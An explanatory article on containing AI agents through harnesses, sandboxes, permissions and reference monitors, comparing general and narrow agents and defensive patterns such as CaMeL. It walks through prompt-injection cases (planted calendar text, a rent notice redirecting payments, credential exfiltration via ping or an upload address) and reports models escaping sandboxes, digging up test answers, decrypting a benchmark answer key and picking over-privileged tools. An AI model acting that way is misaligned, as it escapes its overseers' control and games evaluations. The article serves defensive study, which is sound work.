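# Containing general-purpose and narrow AI agents: where limits, permissions and monitoring belong

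## What are the parts of an AI agent, and what makes an agent general or narrow?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, usually over many steps. Companies now sell agents that answer customers, sort e-mail, write and test programs, or operate a desktop computer for its owner. Some can take only a few actions, each of which a developer wrote and checked in advance, while others can do almost anything a person at the keyboard could. Containment means limiting what an agent can do, as opposed to influencing what it tends to do through training and instructions. The possible places for a limit depend on the agent's parts and what passes between them.

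### One request through the loop

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's support agent to ask why a refund has not arrived. A program combines the message with the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The program sends this block of text, called the context, to the model. The context is the only input the model receives for that call. The model returns text, in this case a short structured passage that names a tool, such as `look_up_order`, and gives an order number.

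No order has been affected so far. The program recognises the passage as a tool call, runs the lookup function and gets back a line of data showing that the shop paid the refund to an expired card. It adds that line to the context and calls the model again. The model may then produce another tool call or an ordinary reply. If it produces a reply, the program sends it to the customer and stops.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, treat this loop as the most basic piece of agent infrastructure. It takes a prompt, invokes the model, executes an action, observes the result and repeats. On their account, a language model alone is not an agent because it has no memory between calls and no means of acting. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how a model without tools lists the steps and the user carries them out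 one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the e-mail.

The model alone cannot change anything in the world. If it outputs a command to delete every file on a disk, the files remain unless another program runs the command. Hard limits on an agent are possible because every effect passes through conventional software, which engineers can inspect and restrict.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a tool call in a single line, `execute(name, input) → string`. A name and an input go in, and a string comes back. The call has the same form whether the tool is a container on a server or somebody's phone, and whether the action is trivial or ruinous. Judging how much damage a call could do therefore requires looking at the tool itself.

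### The parts and their names

The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, builds the context and routes the tool calls. A tool is code that the model can call through the harness, such as a database query, an e-mail function or a shell (a program that executes any command typed into it). A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, network and processes the code inside it can reach. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes its sandboxes as small Unix-like machines with a filesystem, a shell, installed packages and any data the developer has attached.

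Most useful tools also need a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves to a service that the caller is authorized to use it. An agent that reads a mailbox needs one somewhere in the system, but the model does not necessarily have to see it. OpenAI tells developers to supply credentials when the sandbox starts and to keep them out of prompts, instructions and task files, because anything in the context can appear in the model's output.

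The session log is the lasting record of a run. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* defines it as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. Software can add entries to an append-only log but cannot alter old ones. The log is separate from the context, which has a maximum length. On a long task, the harness has to summarise or drop older material from the context to make room, but the log keeps that material, so an engineer can reconstruct the run afterwards.

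The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to outside applications. It distinguishes hosts (the applications that contain the model), clients (the connectors inside a host) and servers (the services that offer data and tools). A company with a calendar product can write one MCP server, and any compatible agent can then use it. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Downloads measure use only loosely, but they leave little doubt that the protocol has spread widely. MCP matters for containment because whoever connects a new server gives the agent new actions without changing the model.

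### Where the harness ends

Authors agree that the model's weights lie outside the harness, but disagree about what else does. OpenAI describes the harness as the control plane, which handles the agent loop, model calls, tool routing, approvals and tracing. It distinguishes the harness from the sandbox, where commands run and files change. Anthropic similarly separates the session, the harness and the sandbox. Both companies recommend running the harness and the sandbox in separate environments.

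Gertler and colleagues define the "harness" more broadly, as everything that mediates between the model and its environment. They exclude only the weights, the training data and the thing the agent works on, such as a codebase, so tool interfaces and the sandbox count as parts. They include the sandbox because different sandbox settings produce different capabilities and different failures. They divide the harness into eight components and illustrate each with the same imaginary research agent, which works through a browser.

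| Component | What it controls | In the browser-based research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides a task, orders its steps and stops | Plans searches, compares sources in stages, stops once it has answered the questions |
| Context and memory | What the model sees, and what persists between turns or sessions | Research question, retrieved pages, working notes, a lasting source list |
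| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist, and how text becomes action | Search, open a page, extract text from a PDF, write notes |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Prefer primary sources, record addresses, flag conflicts |
| Sandboxing | Boundaries on files, network and processes | Certain domains and one project folder; no running of downloaded files |
| Permission model | What is automatic, what needs approval, what is forbidden | Reading is automatic; signing in or uploading needs the user's consent |
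| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on output, and records for diagnosis | Checks that cited pages support the claims; logs visits and tool calls |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle | Checkpoints, retries, time limits | Saves progress after each stage, retries failed pages, stops at a limit |

To count as a component in this scheme, a part must recur across systems, be able to fail separately from the others, and plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. The second criterion matters most for containment. Sandboxing and permissions, for example, can fail separately, although both concern security and some reporting templates merge them. A process inside a sound sandbox can still delete the work in its own folder, which is a permissions failure. If a process escapes its sandbox, even a cautious approval rule cannot restrain it.

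The scheme also separates operational knowledge from permissions. A standing instruction such as "never delete customer records" is text that the model reads. It may well change the model's behaviour, but it can't enforce anything. A mandatory check needs code outside the model's control. Calling both instructions and permissions "guardrails" in product descriptions obscures this difference for buyers.

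Gertler and colleagues derived their eight parts mainly from coding agents and say it is still a hypothesis that the parts fit other kinds. They make a stronger case for describing the harness. They cite a test on 50 mobile-programming tasks in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% with one coding harness and 12% with another. The comparison did not equalise computing effort, so the sixfold gap is not a clean measure of the harness's contribution. Still, it shows that an account of what a model can do is incomplete without the harness. The narrower usage, in which "harness" means the loop and the routing, is more useful for deciding where a limit belongs, because the tools and the sandbox then keep their own names and can have their own limits.

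### General and narrow

A general-purpose agent has tools that allow arbitrary actions, typically through a shell, a code interpreter or a browser. A narrow agent serves one purpose and has tools that allow only a fixed set of actions, which a person can review. The number of tools doesn't determine which kind an agent is. An agent with forty tools is narrow if each tool only reads one kind of record, while an agent whose only tool is a shell is general, because the shell takes programs as input and the number of possible programs is unlimited.

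The model's ability does not settle whether an agent is general or narrow either. A developer can put the same model behind a support bot and a coding agent, and even the strongest model can only look up orders if `look_up_order` is its only tool. Gertler and colleagues fairly point out that how general an agent is in practice depends on the model and the task as well as the tools. A weak model with a shell, for example, will fail at much of what the shell permits. But containment has to cover everything the tools permit, because an error or an attacker may cause actions that ordinary use never would.

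An agent's stated purpose can be a misleading guide to how general it is. A sample program in OpenAI's guide sets up an agent named "Tax prep assistant" with tax instructions and the guide's default capabilities, which include file editing and a shell. Although its name and instructions are narrow, the agent can take the same kinds of actions as a general-purpose agent, and what those actions can reach depends on the sandbox.

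The first of four examples, the shop's support bot, is at the narrow end of the scale. It can look up an order, issue a refund below a set amount and pass the conversation to a person. Its developer could list on one page everything it will ever be able to do.

An e-mail assistant that can search, read, draft and send is more general. Its list of actions is just as short, but the inputs are open, since "send" can carry any text to any address and "read" brings strangers' words into the model's context. Removing "send", so that the user has to send each draft, makes the assistant considerably narrower.

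Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine with access to files, the shell and the network. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* that coding agents have limited usefulness without such access. Claude Code is meant for programming, but a shell that can run a test suite can also run commands unrelated to programming.

The last example is a personal assistant with a whole computer, including a browser already signed in to its owner's accounts. It can take roughly the same actions as its owner.

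How much an agent can do is separate from how much it can reach. Anthropic uses the term "blast radius" for the damage an agent could do with the access it has. Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. From there, the code can reach only two parts of the user's real disk, a folder the user selected and a settings folder. The agent is general because it can run any code, but that code's reach stays small until the user connects further services. Conversely, a bot whose only tool pays invoices is very narrow but could empty an account.

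### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the ways an agent can do damage by whether they originate with the user, the model, or someone outside. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness. A user may want to get around an annoying check, or may order a destructive command without understanding it.

Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to complete a task, looked through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were running on so they could decrypt its answer key. In its experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. These are the company's reports about its own systems and include no rates, so they establish that such behaviour occurs but give little indication of how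 often.

Outside attackers attack the agent through tools, files and the network. Some of their methods are as old as networked computing, but prompt injection is specific to language models. In prompt injection, text makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, traces the weakness to how a model takes in its input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all arrive as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts have authority.

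Database programmers once had a similar problem, when text that a visitor typed into a web form could turn into a database command. They solved it by sending the command and the text separately, so the text could never become part of the command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train models to ignore any orders inside them, but persistent attackers have kept getting through. The researchers conjecture that attackers always will, as long as the model itself has to keep instructions and untrusted text apart. Banning agents from following any instructions in outside text would not help much, because an agent that reads the manual for unfamiliar software has to follow some of its instructions.

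Injection is indirect when the text comes in with a document, web page or tool result, and direct when it comes through the user. Direct injection can be hard to spot. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded a colleague to run a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a request to send out private credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes would have had nothing to detect. The exercise also shows that sources of harm can overlap, since the attacker in the scenario was an outsider who acted through an honest employee.

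Limits on an agent's actions work without a diagnosis of what caused it to attempt a forbidden one. If a credential never enters the sandbox, code in the sandbox cannot send it anywhere, whether the attempt began with a user, a model or an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes as its objective preventing forbidden actions "regardless of their cause".

### Principles from the 1970s

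Running untrusted programs is an old problem. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Systems at the time could not support this safely, because their designers had assumed well-meaning users and built the controls to catch accidents. Anderson's panel held that designers must plan for a malicious user from the start, since a system has little chance of being made secure later. The panel also had a low opinion of testing a system by having a team try to break in, because a team's failure to break in does not show that the system has no flaws.

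A year later, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the data leaking to the program's owner. He observed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. The same holds for agents, so nobody can tell from a model's test scores whether it is contained. According to Lampson, a program can leak data by leaving it in storage that others may read, by hiding it in a legitimate output such as the bill for its services, or by using a covert channel, which is something never meant to carry information. For instance, it can vary the load on the machine in a pattern that another program can observe.

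Forbidding the program to call any other program would close all these routes, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical. His workable version required anything a confined program calls to be trusted or confined. For an agent, this means a limit on the model's shell does little if the shell can call an unrestricted service that will do the forbidden thing.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, two of which now appear in nearly every discussion of agent security. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. The paper opens with the example of an airline where a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings, and the clerk at the gate can also print the passenger list. The airline may want to withhold the list from the reservation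 clerk so that a police request for it goes to a manager. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers tend to be less strict.

The reference monitor is the component that compares each requested action with a policy and allows or refuses it. The concept emerged from the Air Force's studies in the same years. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Designers want it to be small enough for people to examine line by line.

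*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these ideas to agents. The trusted computing base includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, but not the model or, usually, the tools and their outputs. The monitor can consist of several programs, such as a gateway that checks tool calls and a proxy that checks outgoing network traffic, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them. In the shop, a customer's clever message might lead the model to request a 900-dollar refund. The gateway finds that the order was for 40 dollars and refuses the refund, regardless of why the model requested it.

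This approach fits general agents much less well, as the researchers acknowledge. A phone app usually has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. A general agent has an open action space and gets a new task in everyday language with every conversation, and the permissions it needs may change partway through the task. The rules people want to impose on it, such as "do not share sensitive data", depend on words that no formal policy language can define. The researchers consider it an unsolved research problem to turn such rules into a policy that a reference monitor can enforce. The support bot's developer can avoid most of this problem because the bot has only three known actions, so its policy takes a few lines of code that a colleague can check before launch.

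## Why do general agents carry different risks from narrow ones?

If the support bot's developer adds two actions to the original three, the bot can look up an order, track a parcel, change a delivery address, issue a refund below a set amount and pass the conversation to a person. The developer can still work out the worst it could do by going through that list. An agent with a shell has no such list, and most of the differences in risk between the two kinds of agent follow from that.

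### Effects that fit on a list

Besides the effect of each of the five actions, the developer has to consider how they combine, because the result of one call enters the context and may shape the next. Data can pass from each action to any of the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, counting each direction separately because the risks can differ. An order number can pass harmlessly from the order lookup to the parcel tracker. But couriers write some of the text in the parcel tracker, and if that text reaches the address change, a stranger's note could redirect a parcel. The developer could review all twenty pairs in an afternoon and decide, say, that the bot may change an address only to one the customer has typed in. Longer chains are made of the same pairs, so her review covers every step between actions, although she still has to consider where a chain begins and ends.

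If an agent has a fixed list of actions, reviewers can check every ordered pair of different actions, but the work grows quickly. There are n(n − 1) pairs for n actions, so forty actions give 1,560 pairs, too many to review carefully unless most are obviously harmless.

Giving the bot a shell adds only one entry, "run a command", to its list of tools, but the list is then not much use as a guide to what the bot can do. If the shell can reach the shop's database, the bot can use it to do most of what the other tools do, along with things nobody thought of. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with access tokens. Removing the Drive tool therefore prevents access only if neither of the other routes exists.

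Developers sometimes sort commands into safe and unsafe ones, but it is easy to misjudge a command because its safety depends on everything it does, including things its name doesn't suggest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but let `ping`, a program for testing network connections, run without approval. That exception was enough to leak secrets from a developer's machine.

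In practice, an agent with a shell is limited by which files its account may open, which services its credentials unlock and which network addresses it can contact. An engineer can list these resources, but the list doesn't show what the agent will do with them. An agent that can write to the sales database might correct a typo there or empty a table.

The US standards institute NIST published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. It sorts agents by what their tools may do and whether they work with trusted material.

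| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Answering from a stored document collection | Using one application's interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Research on the open web | Browser use | Use of a whole computer |

The table puts browser use in the middle column, but Stein classes browser control as general-purpose. Stein's choice seems safer for containment, because an agent using a browser signed in to its owner's accounts can buy things, send messages and change passwords. The disagreement still shows that breadth comes in degrees.

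### Likelihood and damage

A narrow agent can fail more often than a general one and still be the smaller risk. Suppose a narrow agent fails in 2 of every 100 runs and each failure costs $200, while a general agent built on a better model fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, but each failure costs $500,000 because the agent can reach the company's main database. The expected loss, the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost, is 0.02 × $200 = $4 a run for the narrow agent and 0.001 × $500,000 = $500 a run for the general one.

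The general agent fails one-twentieth as often as the narrow one, but its expected loss per run is 125 times as high. To bring that loss down to $4, the company could improve the agent until it failed once in 125,000 runs, or restrict its access until a failure cost $4,000. Engineers know how to restrict access, but nobody knows how to train a model to an error rate that low and then prove it.

A trial of 100 runs, taken alone, would also mislead the company into thinking the general agent is safer. The narrow agent has an 87% chance of failing at least once in those runs, compared with 10% for the general agent.

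Anthropic similarly says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures of its own products less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing with the models' capabilities and access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it says it would have refused to do a year earlier. It also judged the possible damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great for release in April 2026. Anthropic accepts the larger exposure because of the value of the work, which the arithmetic above omits. As agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, not using them means giving up more.

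The likelihood of a failure also depends on whether somebody is trying to cause it. Anthropic reports that, in a prompt-injection test from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt to what they saw. The single-attempt rate is the better guide to the risk from a stray malicious web page, while the higher rate better fits an attacker who has picked a target. If a successful attack causes the invented damage of $500,000, a 5% chance of success gives one determined attack an expected loss of $25,000.

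The damage an agent can do depends on its breadth, but also on what its actions affect and whether they can be undone. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing the software that vets an agent's tool calls, grades unneeded calls by whether anyone can undo the effect and how far it reaches. A reversible read of the user's own data gets a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that touches a third party or money gets 27. The weights are a judgement, but the two properties are sensible, and a bot that only pays invoices scores badly on both. By contrast, Anthropic lets Claude run arbitrary code in its chat product, but in a temporary container on the company's servers with no access to the user's own files. Anthropic calls the blast radius minimal and admits that this setup also limits what Claude can do. General agents tend to be more dangerous because people connect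 them to more things in order to make them useful.

### Rules for tasks nobody described in advance

A developer can't fix a general agent's permissions in advance, as they could for a phone app. Suppose a user asks her assistant to "sort out the Lisbon trip". At first the assistant only needs to read her calendar. Then it finds that the airline has cancelled the flight, so it needs access to the airline's website, a payment card, and a colleague's address in order to move a meeting. Nobody could have listed all of these at the start. Granting every permission upfront would give the assistant a payment card for every trip, even when it only needed to read the calendar.

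Some of the agent's new needs also come from text it reads during a task, such as a booking site's instructions for rebooking. Web browsers face a comparable problem, because pages load new code while they run. But a browser can check each script's address against rules set by the site's owner and confine an embedded page to its own frame. With agents, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, the available ways of confining it are at best probabilistic, and the user has seldom chosen the sources as a site's owner chooses scripts.

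Even if the right policy were known, someone would still have to enforce it at a point where software can check the agent's commands, and those commands look very different from the rule. If the rule is "share nothing sensitive", the software has only a program's name, a file path, a destination and a number of bytes to check. These details aren't enough to determine whether the file is sensitive, which depends on its contents and on who receives it. A salary table, for example, may go to the payroll firm but not to a customer. The researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

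Conventional computers divide permission decisions among layers of software, so that the layer with the relevant information makes each decision. The operating system controls which folders a browser may write to, but it has no information about cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to a website. The browser has that information, so it controls which site receives which cookie. A general agent turns an English sentence into a shell command with no layer in between.

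Besides limiting what an agent can do, narrow tools restore some of that layer. `issue_refund` works with orders, amounts and customers, so the shop's gateway could refuse the 900-dollar refund by comparing two numbers. If the agent made the same refund with a shell command, the checking software would receive a line of database code and would first have to identify it as a refund.

A second model could read the command and judge whether it shares anything sensitive, since models can interpret a word like "sensitive". But its answers vary, and an attacker can write text that fools it too, so it cannot provide a guarantee. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on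 the current class of language models. Some defences do not rely on a language model. A sandbox without a network connection, for example, can stop all data from leaving over the network. But most useful work needs a connection, and once someone opens one, the sandbox cannot ensure that only harmless data leaves.

### How narrow agents still fail

#### Through arguments

Each of the bot's five actions can have as many different effects as its arguments allow. An argument is a value the model supplies with a call, such as an order number or an amount. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a banking task in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the standing rent payment to match. The agent has to call a tool that updates a scheduled payment. An attacker who has planted text in the notice wants the agent to call the same tool, but to update a different payment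 with a different recipient. A check that looks only at the tool's name has to allow both calls or refuse both.

Even a fixed set of tools allows many possible calls. For 16 banking tasks, *Ajar* generated a sample of 573 distinct combinations of task, tool and arguments. The researchers then tested several defences on a rent update, using the correct call and three with wrong amounts. One defence, which uses a model to classify each request, allowed only the correct call. Another, which writes a list of permitted calls for each task, allowed all four. A third, which tracks where data came from, refused all four. One task is too few to rank the defences, but the results show that a narrow tool still needs carefully designed checks.

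Fixing an agent's sequence of actions beforehand leaves a similar weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to two actions before it starts: reading today's calendar and e-mailing the schedule to the user's boss. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can alter what the e-mail says.

#### Through credentials

A tool with one small function can hold a credential that allows much more. Suppose `look_up_order` connects to the shop's database with an administrator's password. The model can ask only for orders, but a flaw in the tool's code would expose every table. If the credential could read only the orders table, the same flaw would expose only orders. So the developer's list of tools correctly describes the bot's possible effects only if each tool's credential is as narrow as the tool itself.

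A sandbox does not protect against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job, as McKerchar notes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos. If the agent holds a secret and has internet access, it can leak the secret without leaving its sandbox. Sophos sells some of the monitoring products that the article recommends, though this point does not depend on them.

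#### Through a dangerous combination

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. Each may be harmless alone, but an agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to fetch the data and send it out.

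None of this requires a shell. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read private code and public comments, which anyone can post, and it could publish proposed changes that outsiders could see. It had the whole combination even though it served only one website and did nothing unusual for that site. The e-mail assistant has it too, since it reads a private inbox that strangers can write to and can send e-mail to any address. Removing its ability to send e-mail closes the most obvious way for data to get out, but Willison lists others that are easier to overlook, such as loading an image from an outside server or a link that the user clicks.

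The support bot's developer can check her twenty pairs for this combination. She can mark the actions that bring in strangers' text, those that read private records and those that send anything out, and then look for a chain that joins them. A general agent with a browser and access to private files can do all three, because the browser both brings in strangers' text and sends data out. A narrow agent has the combination only if its developer chose tools that create it, while a general agent has it by default unless someone removes a part, for example by keeping private data off the machine.

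Willison's test covers theft but not destruction, since an agent that cannot communicate outside could still delete everything it can reach. McKerchar cites a broader version, the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive systems, or change things outside itself. McKerchar concedes that the rule forbids combining most of the abilities people want from agents, and that companies have abandoned trials of agents that were too constrained to be useful.

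It is less clear how often criminals exploit the combination. McKerchar describes the best-known cases as research demonstrations and says that no widely understood, company-wide catastrophe had yet occurred. He also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. The increase suggests that attackers have begun to try, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

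#### Through an interface wider than it looks

An agent is narrow only because its interface limits what it can do, so if the interface permits more than its designers realized, the agent can do more than they intended. Anthropic learned this with Cowork, whose sandbox could contact only approved internet addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. That address also accepted file uploads to any customer's account, and an outside researcher showed that data could leave the sandbox that way. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting access to every function available there.

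In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents turned a service for downloading software packages into a way to make arbitrary internet requests, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Permission to download packages would have looked narrow on a diagram, and a less capable model might never have found the extra function. Switching to a better model can therefore reveal that an interface always allowed more than it appeared to.

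### What the comparisons measure

A direct test of the argument would give one model the same tasks once with narrow tools and once with a shell or browser, attack both versions equally, and record how often the attacks succeeded and how much harm they did. Few such comparisons exist, and the closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, measure something slightly different.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents with specialised tools, 15 used coding agents and 8 used agents that operated a computer through its screen. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model makes a large difference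 to the likelihood of a hijack. The results provide little evidence about the effect of an agent's breadth, because the attackers' goals differed between scenarios such as shopping and coding, and participants chose where to spend their effort. Participants could also read the conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers seldom can, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

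In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice between narrow and broad tools. They wrote 544 simulated tasks, provided six tools for each, three with modest privileges and three with greater ones, and checked that any of the six could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. The worst, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

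Temporary errors made the habit worse. Yang and colleagues made the modest tools fail for reasons unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to a more powerful tool in only 5 cases, but it switched to one in 13 cases after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. *Ajar* tests defences, whereas these experiments involved no attacker and tested the model's own choice of tool. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of ordinary use, similarly found that models chose a more powerful tool because a modest one lacked an optional feature. Adding narrow tools to an agent that already has a shell therefore does not make it a narrow agent, because it may well use the shell anyway, especially when network errors make the narrow tools fail. But these experiments count uses of unnecessarily powerful tools, which do not always cause harm.

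The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its breadth. In one experiment in *SEAL* (2026), an attack tuned on a small model with three tools failed when the same model had twenty, but it worked two-thirds of the time once the researchers tuned it on a larger set. The extra tools stopped the first attack because it had not been tuned for them, but they did not make the agent safe.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) surveys other recent benchmarks of agent privilege. They test whether models misuse privileges under attack, how much privilege a defence leaves open, and whether a model can write a minimal set of permissions for a task. None of them compares harm from a broad agent with harm from a narrow one. Such a comparison would also have to specify the agents' settings, because the same product can be broader or narrower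 depending on how it is configured. *AuthorityLens* (2026), for example, distinguishes three modes of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, from asking for approval to full access, and measures the agent's authority separately for each.

Use of general tools is growing. Stein classified 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and estimated their use from downloads. General-purpose tools made up only about 14% of the tools, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2026. Software that could change things as well as read them accounted for 94% of general-purpose downloads. Narrow tools with high stakes multiplied too. The number of published servers with a payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

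The figures are rough because they track downloads rather than use and miss the tools that many companies build but never publish. A language model sorted the tools into narrow and general, and human experts agreed with it only 72% of the time, so the nine-point rise is less certain than the number of tools behind it might suggest. Stein also doesn't measure risk directly, but expects the growth of general tools to bring a larger attack surface and more damaging mistakes.

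## How much protection does narrowing an agent give?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models, so they ask which useful agents developers can secure today. In June 2025, they proposed designs that keep agents from solving arbitrary tasks. In every design, once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering an action that harms the system or its surroundings. This rule also covers what the agent writes, including links that could leak private data when the user clicks them.

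In a commentary on a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a model's context controls everything the model produces afterwards, including its tool calls. The assumption is pessimistic, since most injection attempts fail, but a design that stays secure under it doesn't depend on how well the model resists those attempts.

### Six patterns

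The action selector is the strictest of the six patterns. It uses the model only to translate the customer's message into a choice from a list of prepared actions, and the model never sees the results of those actions. If the shop's support bot worked this way, a courier's note about a parcel would go straight to the customer's screen. The note might mislead the customer, but it could not lead the model to change a delivery address. The bot would also lose the ability to act on what it finds. For example, it could show that a parcel is lost, but it couldn't read that result and then offer a refund.

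Plan-then-execute lets results return to the model, but only after the model has committed to a list of calls. The assistant mentioned earlier, which e-mails a schedule to the user's boss, works this way. The model has received nothing but the request, "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the tool descriptions when it commits to two calls:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
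```

The blank is the body of the e-mail, which the model fills in after reading the calendar. A stranger might send the user an invitation whose description tells the assistant to forward her inbox to an outside address. The harness runs only the calls in the plan, and the recipient was set before the model read the invitation, so the inbox is not forwarded. But the model reads the invitation while writing the body, so John Doe may receive a schedule with a false meeting in it or a request to approve a payment.

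The map-reduce pattern splits a task among separate models. An agent asked to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department starts one model for each file, and each model may answer only yes or no. Another model, which receives the answers but not the text of the files, then sends the email. An attacker who controls one file can get it counted as an invoice, which a forged invoice would also achieve, but cannot affect the other files. The same pattern works for screening job applications, where a dishonest applicant could inflate their own score but not lower anyone else's.

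Willison's dual LLM pattern, from 2023, pairs a privileged model, which plans and calls tools, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model might use the quarantined one to find an e-mail address in a document. The address is stored in a variable, `$VAR$`, and the privileged model can send a message to `$VAR$` without seeing the address, which conventional software inserts when it makes the call. Instructions hidden in the document therefore don't reach the model that holds the tools. They can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, so that the message goes there instead.

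In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a three-step program for the boss's schedule. It stores today's calendar in a variable, `x`, has a quarantined model tidy up `x`, and e-mails the result to John Doe. The model that chose the calls never reads the calendar. A program can also contain loops and conditions, which a fixed list of calls cannot. If the user asks the assistant to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on vacation, for example, the number of messages depends on what is in her mailbox. The protection for the schedule is much the same as before, though. John Doe's address is written into the program, but anyone who can add a calendar entry can influence the contents of `x`.

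Context minimisation protects against attacks in the user's own message, which the other patterns mostly treat as safe. A customer might ask a chatbot for a quote on a car and add text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's message from the context before the model writes a reply from the results. The added text is no longer in the context when the model states the price, but it may have influenced the query.

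How much usefulness an agent loses under these patterns depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an e-mail and calendar assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because strangers' messages should seldom determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a company database loses more. If the design keeps all query results from the model, the model can't use them to detect and correct a bad query.

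### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, from the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is a working version of code-then-execute. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a Python program that calls the tools and uses a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read any untrusted text. A conventional software interpreter runs the program and stores each result in a variable that the planning model never reads. Because the planning model writes the program before any results exist, the tool descriptions have to include each tool's output format, which ordinary descriptions often leave out.

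The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a security policy. For example, a policy might forbid e-mailing anything derived from private data to a recipient who is not authorized to read it.

In the schedule example, `x` keeps its calendar label through the formatting step, and the interpreter sends the e-mail if the policy lets John Doe read the calendar. The labels matter more if the user asks the assistant to send the schedule to whoever organised tomorrow's meeting. The recipient's address then comes from the calendar, where an attacker may have put it. If so, the program would make the intended calls but with the wrong recipient, and only a policy on the data could stop the e-mail.

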